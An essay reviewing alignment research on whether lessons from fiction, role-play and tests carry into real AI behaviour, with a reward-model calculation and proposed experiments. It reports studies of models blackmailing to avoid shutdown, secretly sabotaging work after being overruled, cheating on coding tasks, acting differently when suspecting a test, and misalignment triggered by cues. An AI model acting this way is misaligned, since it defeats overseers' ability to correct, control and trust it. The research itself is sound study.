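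Scenarios can also leave out what the AI's job is. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) found across five studies that people rated AI more favorably than humans at upholding moral rules that someone else had made. Earlier research found that people resist letting AI make moral decisions itself. Raters might therefore dislike a scenario in which an AI system rejects a grant application, because they picture it deciding who deserves help. They might accept the same rejection from a real system that only checks whether the applicant declared a conflict of interest.

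Simulated and real lies can also differ in consent, which a transcript may not show. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a con artist has agreed to be lied to, just as a poker player has agreed to be bluffed. A rater who enjoys the con artist's lies is reacting to something the user asked for, so we can't infer whether the rater would accept an uninvited lie about a refund.

Ratings of simulated behavior are reasonable evidence that people condemn an obvious harm, provided the rater knows to judge it as if it were real. They are poor evidence of how people rank different kinds of wrong that are close in severity, especially when the ratings come from role-play that the user asked for. Developers train reward models on such comparisons, and a simple calculation shows how this can go wrong.

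### An invented example

Most reward models use some version of the Bradley-Terry formula to turn scores into predicted preferences. If replies A and B have rewards rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

Suppose a reply's reward is the negative of its wrongness. A chatbot can answer a customer badly in two ways, by lying about a refund or by shouting an obscenity. The ratings below are invented for illustration.

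| Situation | Wrongness of the lie | Wrongness of the obscenity | Chance of preferring the obscenity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversation | 6 | 5 | 0.73 |
| Fiction, both fall by 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Fiction, both fall by half | 3 | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| Fiction, the lie falls by 4 and the obscenity by 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.12 |

In a real conversation, the obscenity is one point less wrong than the lie, so people prefer it 73% of the time. If fiction lowers both wrongness ratings by the same amount, this figure doesn't change. If fiction halves both ratings, people still prefer the obscenity, but less often. If fiction lowers the lie's rating much more than the obscenity's, people prefer the obscenity only 12% of the time.

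These raters need not have changed their moral standards. They may think the lie is mild in a story because no one loses a refund, while the obscenity is nearly as unpleasant to read there as in a real conversation. Their ratings accurately reflect their views of the fiction, but it would be a mistake to treat them as views about real customer service.

Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of comparisons from real and fictional conversations, and the reward model can't distinguish them. Across all the comparisons, people prefer the obscenity about 42.5% of the time. The reward model will therefore score the lie about 0.3 points higher than the obscenity, even in real conversations, where people prefer the obscenity. With these numbers, the lie scores higher whenever fictional comparisons make up more than about 38% of the data.

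A reward model usually receives the conversation as well as the reply, so it can learn to score simulated and real situations differently if the text makes clear which is which. But developers often try to make a test look real to the AI system, while a rater may know that the customer and the money are invented. The rater may then judge a lie leniently, even though it looks exactly like a lie to a real customer in the text the reward model receives.

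The result in this example depends most on the sizes of the drops, which nobody has measured for AI behavior. The formula also equates one point of wrongness with one point of reward. A different conversion would change the percentages, but the reversal would remain.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would show people the same AI acts but vary whether those acts are real, simulated or fictional. It would separately vary the question people answer about them. To avoid lying to raters about what is real, the researchers could run all three versions with an AI agent that hands out bonuses. In some runs, the agent would control real payments of a dollar or two to participants in another study. In others, it would handle test accounts that belong to nobody. In the rest, it would play a crooked paymaster in a story at a user's request.

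The researchers would then look for matching moments across the three settings, such as the agent saying that it has sent a payment when it hasn't, reading a private message or swearing at someone. They would show raters the same short extract each time and tell them accurately where it came from. They would also repay anyone who had lost money. If a few runs didn't produce a good match, researchers could script the agent's words in all three settings and keep the payments real in only one.

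Each rater would answer one of four questions:

1. How wrong was this act within the situation shown?
2. How wrong was it for the AI system to produce this output here?
3. Which of these two outputs would you prefer the AI system to produce here?
4. How wrong would it be for an AI system to do this to a real person who hadn't agreed to it?

Three frames and four questions would make twelve groups. The researchers would also ask raters how much harm they saw, what they thought the act revealed about the system, and whether they believed the description. The belief check matters because nearly half of the people who were told that Russell Williams's confession was acted suspected it was real.

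One score would be the average shift, the difference between an act's mean wrongness rating in the real runs and in the test or the story. The other would be the share of pairs of acts that raters rank in the opposite order when the frame changes. Because people contradict themselves in hard cases, some raters should judge the same pair twice in the same frame, a week apart, while others judge it first in one frame and then in another. Only reversals beyond the rate in the same-frame group would count as an effect of the frame. If 20% of raters reverse their answer when the frame stays the same and 30% do when it changes, researchers would need roughly 300 raters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

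Raters might judge the false payment message just as wrong within the story as in the real run, but think the AI system did little wrong by producing it for a story. That would suggest they apply the same moral standard in both cases but see producing the message for a story as a different act. If they also judged the message less wrong within the story, despite seeing just as much harm to the characters, fiction would have changed their standard.

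Developers would learn most from comparing the answers about preferred outputs with those about real people who hadn't agreed to the act. If ratings fell by similar amounts and few pairs reversed, developers could use comparisons from role-play with some confidence, though they would need to adjust any absolute cutoff for unacceptable behavior. If many pairs reversed when raters chose what they preferred "here", but stayed in order when they judged the same acts toward a real person, the easiest fix would be to change the question.

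## Do AI models carry lessons from fictional and test settings into real ones?

If raters knew which replies came from stories and which from real conversations, and judged them all carefully, the developer would know what people want. But a model trained on those judgments would still have to apply them in situations that no rater had seen.

A model may learn a lesson too narrowly, so that it stops lying about refunds in practice conversations but still lies to real customers, whose messages look different. It may also learn too broadly, so that after earning high ratings for playing a convincing con artist, it deceives a user who never asked for fiction. Developers can't directly set how far a lesson will spread, so they have to train the model and then check how it behaves.

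### Good conduct that stayed close to the test

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", in which models worked as autonomous agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, an AI system reads emails showing that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) reports that models from all the leading companies resorted to blackmail, in up to 96% of runs.

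Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe Anthropic's attempts to train this behavior away. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting a very similar temptation. This reduced misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits of a wider range of situations.

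A very different set of examples, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the AI gave them careful advice, worked better. The AI had no emails to read and faced no threat of being shut down. These conversations matched the best result from the near-copies with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and they did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misconduct was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

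Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from a gap in Claude's training. Nearly all of its safety training was in chat, so when it acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text, including science fiction about AI. The scenario resembled the opening of a dramatic story, and Claude continued the story. In one sabotage test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits this explanation.

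If so, training models on stories in which an AI behaves well might help. The researchers used clearly fictional stories, none of them specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of these stories, together with documents about Claude's constitution, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, so the stories themselves had some effect. The researchers don't know which features of the stories mattered.

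Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a similar effect in models they trained from scratch. They added synthetic documents about AI, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, to about 1% of the training text. Without these documents, the model chose the misaligned option in 45% of written scenarios. Documents about well-behaved AI reduced this to 9%, and documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%. On scenarios that the documents had not covered, those about well-behaved AI still reduced the rate, from 40% to 6%, but those about misbehaving AI made no difference. The experiment mixed fiction with other genres, so it can't show how much the fiction contributed.

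### Insecure code with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a clearer example of a lesson that spreads too far. They fine-tuned finished models, which means they trained them further on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant wrote code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The models then began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

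In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same flawed code, but at the user's request and for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request explains the flawed code, so there is no need to assume malice. Writing flawed code for a teacher who asked for it is a different act from hiding the same code in a customer's program.

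Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a technique in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior during training, then removed it at test time. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

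Tan and colleagues then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training examples that normally cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code, and this almost eliminated the wider misconduct. With the insecure code, a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaws had no such effect. They argue that a model told to misbehave is already likely to do so, so training changes its general behavior less. In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), instructions that drew out more of the bad behavior before training left less of it afterwards, which supports this explanation.

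### The bad behavior can wait for a cue

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisited the educational examples and found that the stated purpose had not made them harmless. GPT-4.1 behaved well when asked ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck, but some of its answers were misaligned when the researchers presented the same questions as material for a class. The table compares stating an educational purpose with two other ways of limiting the spread of insecure code.

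| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts resembling the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, flawed code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% flawed code mixed with helpful chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, flawed code followed by 10,000 helpful chats | near 0% | 0.4% |

GPT-4o showed almost no such effect with the educational examples (0.3%), so the result depends on the model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 sets of training data. They warn that misalignment rates also vary with the questions, the judge and the cutoff, so comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments.

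In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues presented the trained behavior as role-play. An earlier team had trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, all in an unusual format. When asked its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers when tested without the instruction, but almost every time when tested with it.

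The name also came back under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite, so the lesson does not seem to stay inside the game. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name, while others gave it up to 90% of the time. The models had partly learned to respond to the form of an instruction rather than to what it permitted.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same problem with an invented marker for unsafe training text. Every prompt containing the marker increased misalignment, and negating the prompt often failed to prevent this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brought back more of the suppressed behavior when the model's internal activity resembled its activity under the training instruction. This resemblance predicted the effect better than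 similarity between the texts did, which may help developers choose which prompts to test.

Dubiński and colleagues also looked for ways to weaken the cue. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When later given the original instruction, the model produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the wrong answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the examples also helped, but neither change removed the problem.

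In work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training, and its misconduct spread well beyond them. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says that it attempted sabotage while working in a real codebase. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that standard training on human feedback then improved its behavior in chat but not in agent tasks, so the correction carried over less widely than the misconduct had. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed substantially reduced how far the misconduct spread.

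### When the model suspects a test

A model could also learn to behave well only when a situation looks like a test. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often in runs where it wrote that the scenario was real than in runs where it wrote that the scenario was a test.

This could mean that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. But the researchers didn't control which runs contained which remark. When the model was already reasoning cautiously, it may have been more likely both to mention a test and to avoid blackmail.

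Later results don't show a consistent pattern. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 newer models in a fictional AI laboratory whose managers had overruled the model's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it had mentioned that the scenario might be a test and 4 of the 8 where it hadn't. Only one of the other 11 models intervened secretly, in a single run.

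There were too few runs to rule out a sizable effect in either direction. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by testing them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so ranking the models by these rates would be unfair. Still, suspecting a test doesn't necessarily improve a model's behavior. If a model treated a suspected test the way players treat a game, it might behave worse because it would assume nobody could get hurt.

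*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeats the 2025 study more closely, using the same blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios. The newer models refused or hedged, and many of the hedges were refusals cut off for length. This is weak evidence of better behavior in general, because the scenarios are now public and the models may have learned about them. The paper calls for harder, less public tests. Kutasov and colleagues avoided the problem of prior exposure by using models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the scenarios.

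Experiments that change a model's apparent suspicion that it is being tested give better evidence of cause and effect. Schoen and colleagues added remarks about testing to a model's written reasoning or removed them, and the model's rate of covert misconduct changed, according to a summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It cites one study in which such remarks had little effect on open-weight models and another in which they made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

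A model's written output may also be an unreliable sign of whether it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes models that scored as safer after training on documents about how tests are designed, although they never mentioned being tested. Developers can partly avoid this problem by making tests more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), when tests simulated ordinary use, three measures of test awareness in GPT-5.2 were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. Traditional tests produced much higher levels.

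### Can written answers stand in for actions?

Many safety tests don't let the model act, but describe a situation and ask what it would do, much as researchers ask people about trolley problems. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers can't show how safe an AI agent is. They question whether the answers are honest, and they point out that a questionnaire tests only the language model, while an agent also includes the software that feeds the model information, gives it tools and carries out its commands.

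They imagine asking a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid retirement. The threat is explicit in the question, and the model only has to answer yes or no. An agent in a real office would receive lunch plans, fire safety rules and an email about a software update, and would have to infer that the update meant its replacement. It could act in many small steps, each harmless on its own, and adjust its plan as people responded. Memory and planning tools would also change how it reasoned. A good answer would therefore be weak evidence of how the agent would act, unless behavior stayed the same across all these differences.

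They cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents, which is direct evidence that answers and actions can differ. They also point out that tools make models more capable, but this is weaker evidence because it shows that an agent can do more, not that it would choose differently. In one study, a model with tools correctly answered 27.3% of a set of questions about dates, against 3.9% for a similar model without tools.

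The critique also applies to training. If developers mostly reward good answers in chat, the good behavior may not carry over to agents, and an agent trained with one set of tools may behave differently with another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary. They accept that questionnaires can be valid for risks that arise in chat and invite researchers to show that some also predict what agents do.

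Kutasov and colleagues offer the best reply to this critique so far. They trained experimental models on different amounts and mixtures of constitution documents. The models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values also blackmailed less in the agent test. Training on the advice conversations also greatly reduced misconduct by agents, even though those conversations were only chat. So the gap between chat and action isn't always as wide as the critique suggests.

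The reply is limited because the models in the comparison were closely related. More documents may have improved both scores, and the same questions might not predict how a model trained differently would behave. The blackmail in the test was also simulated. The correlation supports using those questions to compare versions of Claude during development, but not using them to certify an unfamiliar agent before it handles someone's money.

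### Marking fiction in training data

Models usually follow a label in a prompt that says a story is fiction, but such labels can fail to stop a model from learning the wrong lesson when it is trained on the story. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B on documents containing invented claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic sprint. Although strongly worded notices before and after each document described it as untrue, the trained models identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. A method that adjusts the training updates, with no notices in the text, raised this to about 91%.

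Penman also cites an experiment on conduct by Mayne and colleagues, in which a model trained on misbehavior labelled as forbidden adopted it almost as often as a model trained on the same examples without labels. This seems to conflict with the success of inoculation, which also adds only a few words. Tan and colleagues' explanation may resolve the conflict. Misconduct is expected from an obedient assistant when an instruction asks for it, but it is still surprising when a label forbids it, so training has to make the model more inclined to produce it.

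In an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that attributing a document to a known fiction author reduced models' false beliefs more than stating that the document was false. Models can tell well-known fiction from fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that a model gave real things an average probability of 0.994 of being real, and famous fictional ones 0.002.

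But a model can know that a character is invented and still behave more like that character. The stories about admirable AI changed behavior even though they were clearly fictional. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that training a model to play a character could make it speak fluently in that role while barely changing what it internally treated as true. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) found that fiction and role-play that had passed safety screening could still make a small model misaligned.

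Developers who train a model on fiction therefore need more than a disclaimer. If a training example contains a story about a crooked paymaster, it should also include the user's request for that story, so that the dishonest lines are part of doing what the user asked. Developers should then test the model without the request, with the request reworded, and with the opposite instruction. They also have to consider what the model learns from the stories about how an AI behaves, even when any reader would know they are fiction.

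Nobody has tested this advice directly. The inoculation experiments used code, trivia and short biographical answers, not human ratings of role-play, and nearly all the tests of conduct were simulated. A better experiment would train three copies of one model on the same false message about a payment. The first copy would see it in a story that a user had requested, the second in a story labelled as fiction, and the third with no explanation. Each would then handle small real payments, which the researchers would guarantee. If only the third copy lied to the people waiting for their money, a clear request or label would have stopped the model from applying the story's lesson to real payments, but if the second also lied, the label would not have been enough to prevent this.
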